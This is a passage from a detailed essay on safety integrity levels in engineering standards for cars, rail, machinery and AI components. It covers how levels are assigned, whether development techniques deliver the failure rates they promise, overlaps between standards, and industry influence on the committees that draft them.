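Khastgir and colleagues found that the first edition gave too little guidance. It had one table that linked severity to speed and type of collision, but nothing comparable for exposure or controllability.

The German car industry association has a separate catalogue for exposure, VDA 702 (VDA, 2023). It lists driving situations with an exposure class for each, which experts assign from data where they have it. The association intends it as a database for the whole industry. The catalogue considers both how long a situation lasts and how often it occurs. This addresses a problem Krisper described, in which an analyst can change the class by switching from one measure to the other. Krisper also pointed out that the standard's examples put "a few times a year" in E2 and "once a month or more" in E3,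 with no clear border between them.

Other industries go further and publish a level for each function. In *SIL Allocation and Allocation Methods*, Lundteigen and Rausand list the use of minimum SILs from a Norwegian oil and gas guideline as one of the standard ways to assign a level. An engineer who uses such a list does not have to rate the factors.

The objection to all these aids is that they fix one industry's judgement in place. If the experts behind a catalogue underestimate a danger, every company that uses it repeats the mistake, and a regulator may take the companies' agreement as evidence that they are right. Khastgir and colleagues cited earlier research that argued a compulsory method can make results converge without making them accurate. A catalogue may also be a poor guide to uses it leaves out. VDA 702, for example, focuses on ordinary cars and excludes taxis, which spend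 far more of the day in traffic.

Suppliers have a good argument for common rules. If one carmaker rates a steering fault ASIL C and another rates it D, a company that sells the same controller to both must either meet the stricter level for everyone or maintain two versions. Khastgir and colleagues therefore saw consistency along the supply chain as one of the main benefits of such rules.

The reply is strongest for facts that do not depend on the manufacturer, such as how often it rains on German motorways. It is weaker for controllability, which depends on the particular car and its warnings. Even with a catalogue, an analyst can still choose an unduly narrow situation, like the wet road in the braking example.

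### Running a trial

The studies suggest a procedure that a working group could complete between two drafts:

1. Write down the tolerable risk and every assumption behind it, including the number of hazards that share it.
2. Choose about 20 cases, some of them at the extremes and some near a cut point. Include cases whose level most experts already accept, and describe each one in plain language.
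3. Give the cases to several teams from different companies and countries. Have each team record a grade for every factor before it sees the level or talks to the others.
4. Compare the teams factor by factor, and rewrite the definitions that caused the most disagreement.
5. Move the cut points and recalculate the levels from the recorded grades, as Malm and colleagues did.
6. Test the new draft with new teams and new cases, so that practice does not look like improvement.

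The group can also compare experts with the public on factors such as controllability. *Confidence and Reliability in Driving Simulator Based Expert Reviews of ADAS Controllability* compares 15 experts with 49 ordinary drivers in seven simulated situations.

A level that almost nobody chooses, like SIL 1 in the machinery study, suggests a fault in the table. If teams reach the same level through different grades, their agreement is partly luck, and they may disagree on the next case. If most teams disagree with a level that the industry has long accepted, the group has to find out whether the teams or the accepted level is wrong before it adjusts the scheme.

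Cases that cluster just below a costly level deserve particular suspicion, because companies have a strong reason to argue a borderline case down. According to Krisper, moving from ASIL D to C halves the development effort. The 61 people who answered a cost question from Malm and colleagues estimated on average that raising a control system from SIL 1 to SIL 2 adds about 80 percent to the cost, though their answers varied widely. Ratings can also cluster without this motive. In the machinery study, 27 ratings of the mobile machines fell just below SIL 1, although the raters had nothing to gain from a lower level. A working group can check whether cost influenced the ratings by giving the same cases to people who will not have to pay for the result.

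## Attaching requirements to each level, and whether they deliver

After a committee sets its cut points, it must decide what each level requires. For software, this means specifying how rigorous the development work must be, since nobody can show in advance how often a new program will fail. Engineers have argued for more than thirty years about whether more rigorous work produces software that fails less often.

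### Tables of techniques

By the early 1980s programmers had many ways to prevent or find mistakes. Short, a retired engineer and honorary fellow of the Institution of Railway Signal Engineers, writes in *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?* that the drafters of IEC 61508 ranked these techniques in four groups by how well they expected each to work. He thought they must have relied on engineering judgement, because little or no data existed on how well any technique worked. He compared the approach to welding, where a customer who cannot test every weld relies on the process and the welder's competence. Testing every path through a program is just as impractical, since a loop that offers five routes and can repeat up to ten times has about 12 million paths.

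The rail software standard EN 50128 rated techniques in tables like those of IEC 61508, and so does EN 50716, which replaced it in 2023. The rail tables can also make a technique mandatory. From SIL 1 to SIL 4, EN 50716 highly recommends static analysis, which examines code without running it, and measuring how much of the code the tests run, according to *EN 50716 Railway Applications*, a page by Verifysoft, a company that sells testing tools.

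Under CENELEC's EN 50716, developers who leave out a "highly recommended" technique must record their reasons for using an alternative, unless they use a combination that the standard's tables already approve. They may also use a technique that the tables omit if they can justify its effectiveness, so new methods can enter a project before the committee has agreed on them.

One row covers artificial intelligence and machine learning. Developers had misunderstood it, so CENELEC began an amendment in 2026 to explain, for example, that the row does not strictly apply to support tools. The working group decided against loosening the requirements because standards for checking such systems in safety-critical uses were still immature.

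### Two sets of techniques for four rail levels

EN 50128 required the same techniques at SIL 1 as at SIL 2, and the same at SIL 3 as at SIL 4. EN 50716 keeps these pairs and states them in its introduction without giving a reason. The drafters most likely paired the levels because they had no evidence for finer distinctions. Experts may agree that a formal proof is more rigorous than a code review, but they had no data showing which techniques would make software fail a tenth as often.

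The advantage of the pairing is that a small change in the risk estimate would not force the developers to work differently. In the earlier rail example, a twenty-first hazard moved a function from SIL 3 to SIL 4, but the software techniques would stay the same. However, the pairing makes the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3 matter more. It also makes it hard to believe that the techniques produce the failure rates in the SIL table, since SIL 3 and SIL 4 use the same techniques but SIL 4 allows only a tenth as many failures.

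The levels also determine who may check whose work:

| Rule in EN 50716 | Basic integrity | SIL 1 and 2 | SIL 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiers and validators may not design or write the software | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An assessor from outside the project team must judge the software | No | Yes | Yes |
| Designers and programmers may not be the testers of their own components | No | Yes | Yes |
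| The validator may not report to the project manager | No | No | Yes |

EN 50716 also replaced EN 50657, the separate standard for software on trains. Countries had until 30 October 2026 to withdraw conflicting national standards. Software developed under either older standard can still count as compliant, so suppliers can reuse it in new projects.

### Splitting a requirement between two parts

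The strictest level is expensive, and designers can sometimes avoid it by giving the same job to two independent parts. The car industry calls this decomposition, and Part 9 of the 2018 edition of ISO's *Road vehicles* sets out the rules. Designers can split a requirement at ASIL D, the strictest level, into one at C and one at A, two at B, or one at D and one at ordinary quality management. If quality management counts as 0 and A as 1, up to 4 for D, the two new levels always add up to the original.

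The safety goal that a car must not brake hard without a command might have ASIL D. One controller calculates the braking force, and a second compares that force with the pedal position and cuts it off if they disagree. If each controller can prevent the fault by itself, the company may develop both to ASIL B. Engineers write this as B(D) because the original level still applies when they integrate the two parts. The hardware failure-rate target for the safety goal also stays at the ASIL D value, so decomposition relaxes only the work against systematic failures.

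The company must also show that the two parts will not fail together, as they could if both relied on the same pedal sensor. This requirement rules out using two copies of the same program.

Other industries have been more cautious. The British defence standard of 1996 let designers build a SIL 4 function from two independent SIL 3 components, but the part that combined their outputs had to be SIL 4. Redmill was alarmed when someone told him that "two SIL 2s make a SIL 3" under IEC 61508. He said the standard had no such rule. In rail, a CENELEC report of 2001 normally gives software the same SIL as the subsystem it belongs to. CENELEC's later guidance treats physical, functional and process independence as separate matters, so physical separation alone is not enough.

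Programs written by separate teams can still fail together because some inputs are harder to handle than others, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explained in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Suppose that 1 percent of inputs are hard, and that each of two programs fails on a tenth of those and on no others. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. If the programs fail independently of each other among the hard inputs, both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all inputs, or one in 10,000. That is a hundred times the rate of one in a million that would result if their failures were independent across all inputs.

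In the experiments that Littlewood and Strigini cited, using several versions improved reliability, but by much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. This supports adding the second brake controller, but not a fixed rule that two parts at ASIL B are as good as one at ASIL D.

### How long a test would have to run

A company could settle the matter for one product by running it until the failure rate was clear. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper from 1993, calculated how long that would take. They took a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails about once in 10¹⁰ hours, so testers would on average have to wait this long for a single failure:

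| Copies on test | Expected wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli thought companies could rarely afford to test more than ten copies of such expensive systems. A single failure would also give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

Fixing bugs during testing does not shorten the wait enough to make it practical. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08 percent after the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target. At ten inputs a second, the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear, because the bugs that remain late in testing rarely cause a failure.

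Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer should believe after a test with no failures at all. For someone who starts with no opinion about the program, they derived

probability of surviving another t hours = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

where t₀ is the number of hours it has already run without failing. After 1,000 hours, the program has an even chance of surviving another 1,000 hours but only about one chance in a million of surviving another 10⁹. To reach even odds for 10⁹ hours, the observer must first watch 10⁹ hours without a failure.

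An observer could start with more confidence because the developers used a good process, but that confidence needs evidence too. If a process has produced n products and all of them reached the very low failure rate, a similar formula puts the chance that the next one will also reach it at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes, there is still a one in twelve chance that the next product falls short. Few companies could show that even one of their products had reached that rate.

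These limits depend on the system. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a program receives only one input a day and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, the test would take about 1.3 years. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which looks back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini added that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests feasible. The main doubts are then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the testers can recognise a wrong answer.

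For most software, testing can demonstrate much less reliability in practice. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, put the failure rate that statistical testing can generally demonstrate before release at 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ per hour, but even SIL 1 requires a rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour for functions that operate continuously. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508 still highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating SIL 4 software. Another part of the standard acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate such reliability this way.

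### The missing link between techniques and failure rates

If testing cannot confirm the failure rate, a claim to have achieved it rests on the techniques. Redmill, who considered the choice of techniques a value judgement, cited a warning by Hamilton and Rees against concluding that a system has a certain SIL because the customer required it and the developers followed the process for it. The process produces evidence, but someone still has to judge whether the evidence is sufficient. The aviation software standard DO-178B avoids the problem by stating that its levels do not imply a failure rate.

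McDermid (2001), in *Software Safety*, looked for evidence that risk falls as the level rises. Habli and colleagues quote his finding that "the evidence does not support the assumptions" that processes for higher levels produce software with lower failure rates. McDermid acknowledged that his assessment was not conclusive, and a lack of evidence for the link does not show that the techniques do not work.

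Bishop (2005), in *SILs and Software*, replaced the assumed link with a calculation. Suppose that N dangerous faults remain in a program when developers begin T hours of realistic testing, and that they fix each fault the first time it causes a failure. The failure rate afterwards is then at most

N ÷ (e × T), where e is about 2.718

A fault that often causes failures will probably show up during the test, and one that almost never causes them adds little risk later. The worst fault is in between, causing a failure about once in T hours.

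With 10,000 hours of testing, a program can meet the SIL 1 limit if it has on average no more than 0.27 dangerous faults. Bishop treated this as a 73 percent chance that it has none. SIL 4 requires a 99.97 percent chance. Each step up therefore requires techniques that leave a tenth as many dangerous faults, which is hard to reconcile with rail's identical requirements for SIL 3 and SIL 4.

Bishop then applied the formula to a real program of 200,000 lines that a company had developed using a SIL 1 process. The developers had found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous, and Bishop estimated that one or two dangerous ones remained. After 1,060 hours of final testing, the formula guaranteed only 1,440 to 2,880 hours between dangerous failures, while SIL 1 requires at least 100,000. The program then ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, so the estimate was probably pessimistic, but 3,000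 hours is far too short to confirm SIL 1. The system was safe enough for its purpose because other protection limited the effect of a failure.

This was only one project, though Bishop considered it fairly typical. His point about size applies more widely. The same process applied to a 10,000-line program might leave about 0.05 dangerous faults, which would be good enough for SIL 1. A set of techniques cannot guarantee a failure rate that depends so much on the length of the program.

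### The record of rail signalling

The best evidence in favour of the levels comes from equipment already in service. In 2019 Short estimated how often SIL 4 signalling had failed dangerously. He counted the hours of operation of equipment on trains that use the European train control system and of four types of interlocking, the equipment that prevents signals and points from being set for conflicting routes:

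| Equipment | Estimated hours in service |
|---|---|
| European train control units on trains | 3.0 × 10⁸ |
| SSI interlockings | 1.5 × 10⁸ |
| Westrace interlockings | 1.5 × 10⁸ |
| LockTrac L90 interlockings | 0.6 × 10⁸ |
| Elektra interlockings | 0.5 × 10⁸ |
| Total | 7.1 × 10⁸ |

Short knew of no accident caused by a failure of SIL 4 signalling, and reasoned that the public would have heard of one. Since a clean record does not prove that the rate is zero, he assumed one accident in 7.1 × 10⁸ hours, which gives an upper bound of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour. If accidents occur at a constant average rate, this bound holds with only about 63 percent confidence. For 95 percent confidence, the bound would be three times as high, or 4.2 × 10⁻⁹.

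However, the SIL table limits dangerous failures, and most of those do not end in an accident. A signal may wrongly show green when no other train is near. Short estimated the ratio of dangerous failures to accidents from British records of trains passing signals at danger. Between 1992 and 2001, this happened in potentially dangerous circumstances about 200 times a year and led to four accidents in total, or one for every 500 cases. Multiplying his accident bound by 500 gives 7 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. Short allowed for a ratio between 100 and 1,000, rounded the accident bound to 10⁻⁹ and got a range of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶, which is the band for SIL 2.

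The figure is an upper bound, so it does not show that the equipment performed only at SIL 2. It is high partly because Short could not find enough operating hours. He left out most types of interlocking, all axle counters (which detect trains), and the control systems of metros. Short estimated that the rate would fall to about 10⁻⁸, the edge of SIL 4, if the missing interlockings doubled the hours for that group and there were 25 axle counters and 25 remote units for every interlocking. He called this speculation, and before rounding, his inputs give 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, which is still just inside SIL 3.

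The ratio of 500 is also uncertain. A driver who passes a red signal may notice and stop, but one who sees a false green has no reason to brake. False greens may therefore lead to accidents more often. If so, there are fewer dangerous failures for each accident, and the equipment fails dangerously less often than the estimate suggests.

Actual failure records would avoid this step, but suppliers and railways do not publish them. Short knew first-hand of two or three dangerous failures, one of which happened during testing before the equipment entered service. Two failures in 7.1 × 10⁸ hours would be about 3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, well within SIL 4. But the failures he knew of may not have involved the equipment he counted, and he warned that a false green could go unnoticed if nobody was there.

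Short estimated the hours, mostly from manufacturers' brochures, and assumed that each product's numbers had grown at a steady rate. For trains he used a third of the calculated total, because trains do not run all day and the source counted vehicles under contract. He also assumed that nobody had installed any more units after the date of each source, which probably made his total too low.

Some of the equipment is older than the standards whose effect Short wanted to measure. SSI entered service in 1985 and Elektra in 1989. Short argued that the standards codified what good signalling engineers already did, and that some of those engineers helped to draft them. This defence is reasonable, but it means that the record is evidence for the industry's working habits more than for the tables.

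The study supports the view that careful development can produce very safe signalling. It cannot show that the levels work as a scale, because it covers only SIL 4. Testing the scale would require similar records for SIL 2 equipment, to see whether it fails more often. Records from thousands of copies of one interlocking are also mainly evidence about that program, not the next one. Short replied that each copy runs in a different situation, which makes hidden faults more likely to appear. A new program may still have different faults.

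### Alternatives to a list of techniques

Bishop would keep grades for software but give them a different name from the SIL of the whole safety function. He would define each grade by the expected number of dangerous faults remaining in the software, and developers would have to justify their techniques by that measure. The measure would account for program size, but companies would need good records of past faults to estimate it.

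Habli and colleagues proposed that developers base their safety argument on the finished product. For the brake controller, developers would have to show, through tests and analysis of its code, that it cannot command hard braking without a signal from the pedal. Such an argument addresses the danger directly, whereas a completed list of techniques may include work that has little to do with it. But an assessor can check a list more easily, and assessors may disagree about whether an argument is convincing.

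Either approach would benefit from data the industry has not gathered. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini found it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still could not agree on what a developer may claim after following the techniques for a SIL. They noted that nobody collects figures on how often properties that developers have "proved" about a program turn out to be false.

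## Drawing the border with other standards

A level's requirements apply only to hazards within the standard's scope, which the committee sets out in a clause near the front. Narrow scopes help committees finish their work, and a neighbouring subject often belongs to another committee. But a hazard can then be left out of both standards, so nobody grades it, or be covered by both, so two teams grade it differently.

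Automatic emergency braking uses a camera and a radar to watch the road and software to judge whether a collision is imminent, and it brakes if the driver does not. The system can hurt people by failing to brake for a pedestrian, or by braking hard for no reason with another car close behind. Either error can result from a broken part, a limitation of a system that is working as designed, an attack or a poorly trained neural network. The car industry has a separate document for each of these causes.

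### Faults under ISO 26262

ISO 26262 grades hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a short circuit in the brake controller. An unwanted emergency stop on a motorway can need ASIL D. A fault that only switches the system off gets a much lower level, because the driver can still brake. If losing the system is rated C0 or C1 for controllability, as in Van Eikema Hommes's cruise control example, the level is ASIL B at most, even with the highest severity and exposure.

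The pedestrian may die in either case, and only the driver's chance to step in lowers the level. If drivers come to trust the system and stop watching the road, the lower level is no longer justified.

### Why ISO 21448 became a separate document

A car's camera can fail to recognise a pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk even when every part works and the software follows its specification. According to ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), the older ISO 26262 series does not cover this case. It deals only with faults that stop a function from working as intended, on the assumption that the function is otherwise safe.

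The drafters wrote a separate document instead of extending ISO 26262 to cover the camera because the remedies are different. They concede in their introduction that one could call such a limitation a systematic fault, since someone specified or designed the camera inadequately. But code reviews and duplicate processors do not reveal which coats or weather conditions a camera cannot handle. Engineers have to search for those conditions in simulations and long road tests, keep monitoring after the cars are on sale, and then improve the sensor or restrict when the system may operate.

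A separate document also let the committee disturb less existing work. ISO excludes functions, such as airbags and stability control, that already have well-established design and testing methods.

ISO first published *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* in January 2019 as a publicly available specification, a type of document that needs less agreement than a full standard. It had 54 pages and was mainly for emergency braking and for driver assistance in which the driver still supervises the car. The 2022 standard has 181 pages and covers every level of automation up to driverless cars. ISO has listed it for revision since October 2025.

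ISO 21448 has no levels. The company evaluates the risk and sets its own acceptance criteria for the risk that remains after its improvements. It tests known dangerous situations, then looks for unknown ones. If it accepts one dangerous false stop per million kilometres, and such stops occur at random, its test cars must cover about 3 million kilometres without one before it can be 95 percent confident of meeting that limit.

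The 2019 text had an annex on this kind of calculation for false alarms in emergency braking. A company that looks only at false alarms can meet its target by making the system less sensitive, but the system will then miss more pedestrians. The company therefore also needs a criterion for missed pedestrians.

This approach has an advantage over the ASIL because the company has to say how much harm it will accept. But two companies may choose different limits, and regulators have no shared grade for comparing their cars.

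### Attacks and cybersecurity assurance levels

An attacker could also send false radar echoes to make the car brake for an obstacle that does not exist. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, which ISO/SAE 21434 covers. That standard, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), defines risk by the impact of an attack and how easy it would be to carry out. Engineers combine these two factors into a risk value from 1 to 5. They rate physical harm with the severity classes from ISO 26262.

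The standard also describes four cybersecurity assurance levels (CALs), with 4 the strictest. PlaxidityX's *ISO/SAE 21434 Road Vehicles*, a guide from a car security company, explains that a CAL sets how much rigour or effort the security work needs, which makes it similar to an ASIL. But the levels are in an annex, and another vendor's guide, Cybellum's *ISO SAE 21434 FAQ*, says that all the annexes are informative. A company can therefore follow the standard without using CALs.

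A CAL cannot be derived from an ASIL. A brake controller that an attacker can reach only by taking the car apart may need ASIL D but only a low CAL, while a media unit with an internet connection may need a high CAL but no ASIL. An attack can also become easier overnight if someone publishes a method, so companies have to keep reassessing the risk for as long as the car is in service.

The border between ISO 21448 and the security standard depends on intent. If a car brakes for a photograph of a pedestrian on the back of a bus, the cause is a limitation under ISO 21448, but if a prankster puts up the same photograph to stop cars, it is an attack. The camera has the same weakness in both cases, and the safety team and the security team may each leave it to the other.

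Only the carmaker is well placed to see the whole function, because the camera, radar and brakes often come from different suppliers, and each can complete its own work without seeing the rest. ISO/SAE 21434 covers one vehicle function at a time and leaves open how a carmaker divides functions between systems. It requires customers and suppliers to agree on who is responsible for which security work, but they can assign only the tasks they have thought of.

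### Trained networks

Most cameras of this kind recognise pedestrians with a neural network trained on labelled pictures. If few of those pictures showed people in wheelchairs, the network may miss a wheelchair user. An overview table in the 2022 edition of ISO 21448 includes the limitations of AI algorithms in that standard's scope. In December 2024 ISO published another document on the subject, ISO/PAS 8800, which covers safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles.

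ISO/PAS 8800 builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 and has no levels of its own. If a neural network is part of a function with an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), that level still applies, but many of the usual ASIL requirements fit a network badly. A reviewer can check every line of the code that runs the network and learn almost nothing about whether it will detect a wheelchair user, because that depends on millions of learned parameters. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore adds work on training data, testing and monitoring. A failure to detect a wheelchair user now comes under both ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, and the revision of ISO 21448 is an opportunity to decide which takes precedence.

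A joint ISO and IEC report, TR 5469, approaches the same problem for every industry. Published in January 2024, it sorts AI components in two ways. One scale has three classes:

- **Class I:** existing functional safety standards are enough to develop and review the component.
- **Class II:** they are not enough, but developers can identify other methods that make up the difference.
- **Class III:** nobody knows a set of methods that would be enough.

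The other scale describes how a product uses the AI. A network that decides when to brake is part of the safety function and belongs in group A. One that only helps engineers develop the braking software is in group B. A lane-keeping network outside the braking function is in group C because it might still change how often the car has to brake in an emergency. Group D is for AI that cannot affect safety, such as a music recommender on a separate computer.

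Neither scale replaces a SIL, because the class indicates only whether anyone knows how to show that an AI component is dependable enough. A committee could use the class and the SIL together, for example by keeping Class III components out of functions above a certain SIL.

A technical report contains no requirements, so companies cannot claim to comply with TR 5469. ISO and IEC are developing it into a series of technical specifications, TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples, all still drafts in 2025. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a review by the German accident insurers' association, reports that the newest standard for machine controls contains no specific requirements for AI software.

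### The failed merger of the machinery standards

Machine builders have the opposite problem, because two standards grade the same safety function. When someone opens the guard on a saw, for example, a safety function must stop the blade. IEC 62061 gives that function a SIL from 1 to 3, and ISO 13849-1 gives it a performance level (PL) from a to e, with e the strictest. Designers may choose either standard, but they tend to use ISO 13849-1 for hydraulic or pneumatic controls and IEC 62061 when customers ask for SILs.

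The two committees compared their standards in a joint technical report, ISO (2010), which matched the levels by failure rate:

| Dangerous failures per hour | ISO 13849-1 | IEC 62061 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | PL a | None |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | PL b | SIL 1 |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | PL c | SIL 1 |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | PL d | SIL 2 |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | PL e | SIL 3 |

Even this table does not allow a simple conversion. SIL 1 covers two performance levels, so a part labelled SIL 1 may not be good enough for a machine that needs PL c. The table also covers only failure rates, but both standards add requirements against systematic failures. The report found a good match between the two methods of assigning a level, but the Nordic study of machinery ratings did not.

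The 2010 report announced that a joint working group would merge the standards but called for a period of practical experience first. The group was at work by September 2012, according to *Working towards a merger of ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061* (2012). Drafting of the new standard, IEC/ISO 17305, was expected to begin in 2013, according to an article on the Italian site Certifico. The German machine builders' association, VDMA, took an active part. Certifico's *Nuovo progetto di standardizzazione congiunto di ISO/IEC 17305* mentions VDMA's workshop papers and an online questionnaire that helped users and drafters exchange views.

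Jones (2014), in *When two machinery safety standards become one*, expected the merger to introduce no new methods or formulas and to be an easier change than the previous one. Jones worked for Rockwell Automation, which makes industrial controls, and later led the IEC group responsible for IEC 62061.

The merger was cancelled about a year later. Jones, in *Standards delayed, but expect changes to global machine safety in coming years*, traces the cancellation to decisions at the October 2015 plenary meeting of ISO's committee on machine safety. The committee could not reconcile the differences between the standards by its deadline. The merged text had been due to take effect in 2017.

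Jones does not name any country, company or committee that opposed the merger. In his June 2016 Rockwell Automation blog post, *Unified Safety Standard IEC/ISO 17305 Is Cancelled*, he again attributes the cancellation to a lack of time. He adds that the news may have relieved people who feared confusion or major changes. That suggests some reluctance among users, but it is weak evidence of organised opposition. Jones also had reason to be diplomatic, since he was a member of the committees.

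Both standards already had loyal users, which probably made each side less willing to give up its own method. The ISO standard also kept changing during the negotiations. Collier's *Update to BS EN ISO 13849-1, third edition 2015* describes an official request made during the merger attempt that led to an amendment in December 2015. Among other things, the amendment raised the cap on the average time to a dangerous failure from 100 to 2,500 years for the most fault-tolerant designs.

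NHP's *PL and SIL merger cancelled. What does it mean for AS 4024.1?* (2016) explains that the merged text was to replace two parts of Australia's machine safety standard. The cancellation left the standard's drafters without a clear direction.

Pilz, a maker of safety controls, says on its *Functional safety* page that discussions during the failed attempt helped prompt the next revisions of both standards. The IEC published its revision in 2021 and ISO followed in 2023. The joint report's content moved into the two standards, and ISO withdrew the report in 2020. The standards remain separate. A draft amendment to IEC 62061 was out for comment between April and June 2026 (DIN, *Safety of machinery*, 2026), and ISO has a draft revision of ISO 13849-2 out for enquiry.

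The committees have achieved part of what a merger would have done by stating when a part rated under one standard can be used in a system rated under the other. DGUV explains that under the 2023 edition, a designer may build a part with a SIL into a PL system if the part is meant for frequent or continuous use and its maker followed a particular design route in IEC 61508. This takes more work than reading a table, but it makes the designer check some of the assumptions behind the SIL.

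### Why similar levels do not convert

The study that Van Eikema Hommes wrote for the US Department of Transportation compared six standards relevant to car electronics. Only three of them grade risk, and they use different facts to do it:

| Standard | Facts that set the level |
|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Severity, exposure, controllability |
| MIL-STD-882E (US military), hardware | Severity, probability of an accident |
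| MIL-STD-882E, software | Severity, how much control the software has |
| DO-178C (aircraft software) | Severity |

Suppose a software fault disables emergency braking and a pedestrian could die. Under ISO 26262, the hazard gets ASIL B at most if the driver can easily take over. A scheme based on severity alone would rank it at or near the top. In the military standard, software that applies the brakes by itself would rank above software that only sounds a warning. Van Eikema Hommes doubted that warning-only software is always safer, because pilots have had accidents when they lost track of what a partly automatic system was doing.

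The standards also define "hazard" differently. In ISO 26262, a hazard must come from a malfunction and threaten people. The military definition includes any condition that could lead to an accident, and it counts damage to property and the environment as harm. Two engineers using different standards may therefore have different lists of hazards before they grade any of them.

Even the labels are misleading, because level A is the lowest grade for car electronics and the highest for aircraft software. The other three standards in the comparison have no risk levels to convert. The federal safety standards for cars set performance tests, AUTOSAR describes a software architecture, and MISRA C restricts how programmers use C.

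Buyers cannot avoid comparing scales when their parts are rated under a different standard. An ISO group drafting a standard for earth-moving machinery with its own scale realised that suppliers were more likely to rate their parts with a SIL, an ASIL or a PL. The group planned an annex on how to assess bought-in parts, according to a delegate's report in the Japanese journal 建設機械施工 (2016). The safest approach is to ask the supplier for the evidence behind the rating: the failure rate, the development methods and the assumed conditions of use.

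### Checks for a drafter

A committee can find many of these gaps and overlaps by listing the ways a product can hurt someone and marking what each standard does about them. ISO 21448 includes a table of this kind, which assigns causes of danger to standards. For emergency braking, a fuller version might look like this:

| Cause | ISO 26262 | ISO 21448 | ISO/SAE 21434 | ISO/PAS 8800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
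| Brake controller fails | ASIL or QM | Excluded | Outside | Outside |
| Network misses a wheelchair user | Outside | No level | Outside | No level of its own |
| Attacker sends false radar echoes | Outside | Excluded | Risk value, optional CAL | Outside |
| Radio interference disturbs the radar | Covered | Covered | Only if deliberate | Outside |
| Driver stops watching the road | Covered | Covered | Outside | Outside |
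| Owner disables a sensor on purpose | Outside | Excluded | Unclear | Outside |

The hazard in the last row may fall outside all of these standards. ISO 21448 excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use, and it is debatable whether an owner who tampers with their own car counts as an attacker. A committee that excludes a hazard should name the document that covers it and check that the hazard is within that document's scope.

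When a row lists several documents, the level or acceptance criterion in just one of them should decide whether the product is safe enough. The others can still supply test methods. For radio interference, ISO 26262 is a sensible choice if the interference makes the electronics malfunction, and ISO 21448 is a sensible choice if the radar works correctly but cannot detect objects through the noise. The carmaker should also make a named person responsible for each row, so that someone notices if two suppliers have left the same job to each other.

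The committee also needs a rule for conflicts between standards. If two standards require different amounts of the same work, the stricter requirement can apply, as it does when several European rules apply to one medical device. This does not work when meeting one requirement would violate the other. For example, if a command to brake arrives without a valid digital signature, a security engineer would discard it in case an attacker sent it, while a safety engineer might want the car to brake in case the command is real.

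The rule should compare the harm from each response. Discarding the command may be acceptable if the driver is attentive, because the driver can still brake. In a driverless car, discarding it could remove the only protection, so the designers would need a second way to check for the obstacle before the car ignores the command.

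## Getting agreement: who drafts, who votes and who pays

The experts who decide a scheme's factors, cut points and scope mostly work for companies that will have to follow the result. ISO estimated in 2009 that about 50,000 people took part in its technical work, and the IEC estimated about 10,000 for its own. *Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010) reports that most participants come from industry and that their employers cover the cost. A lower level can save a company a great deal of development work, so sending someone may be well worth it.

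### Where influence enters

Whoever writes the first draft sets the text that everyone else has to argue against. A project often begins with an open call for contributions, and a company can submit its own internal policy. If the committee adopts that text, the company has little to change in its own practices. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standards work, described this in *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation of JTC 21 by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. JTC 21 is the joint CEN and CENELEC committee that writes standards for the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence.

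A first draft can also come from an older standard. By December 2023, CEN had taken 35 percent of its standards directly from ISO, and CENELEC had taken 81 percent from the IEC. A company that edits an international text may therefore shape the European one before the European committee meets.

Few members have time to draft. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards. Drafters can also influence the scope, and a hazard outside the scope gets no level.

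National delegations cast the votes, and a company with offices in several countries can join the standards body in each. One expert recalled hearing very similar opinions from people from seven countries, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". Microsoft employees regularly head at least three of the national delegations to JTC 21. They must present their national committee's agreed position, but they also help to form it.

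Anyone can comment during the enquiry, though by then the main choices are hard to reopen. Büthe and Mattli explain that ISO and IEC committees settle the scope and principles before the details, and return to an earlier stage only if members reject the draft outright.

Each channel leaves a trace that an outsider can check:

| Channel | Trace | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Editor's name, wording shared with an older text | Whether others backed the wording on its merits |
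| Expert time | Names of group leaders, experts' online profiles, meeting hosts | Who spoke and who wrote |
| Scope | Scope clauses of successive drafts | Who wanted the change |
| National delegations | Members' names, where the national body publishes them | Whom the consultants work for |
| Enquiry | Differences between the enquiry draft and the published standard | Which comment caused a change |

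The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) recorded that JTC 21's draft on AI risk management went to the European Commission with a revised scope, so an outsider knows which two versions to compare.

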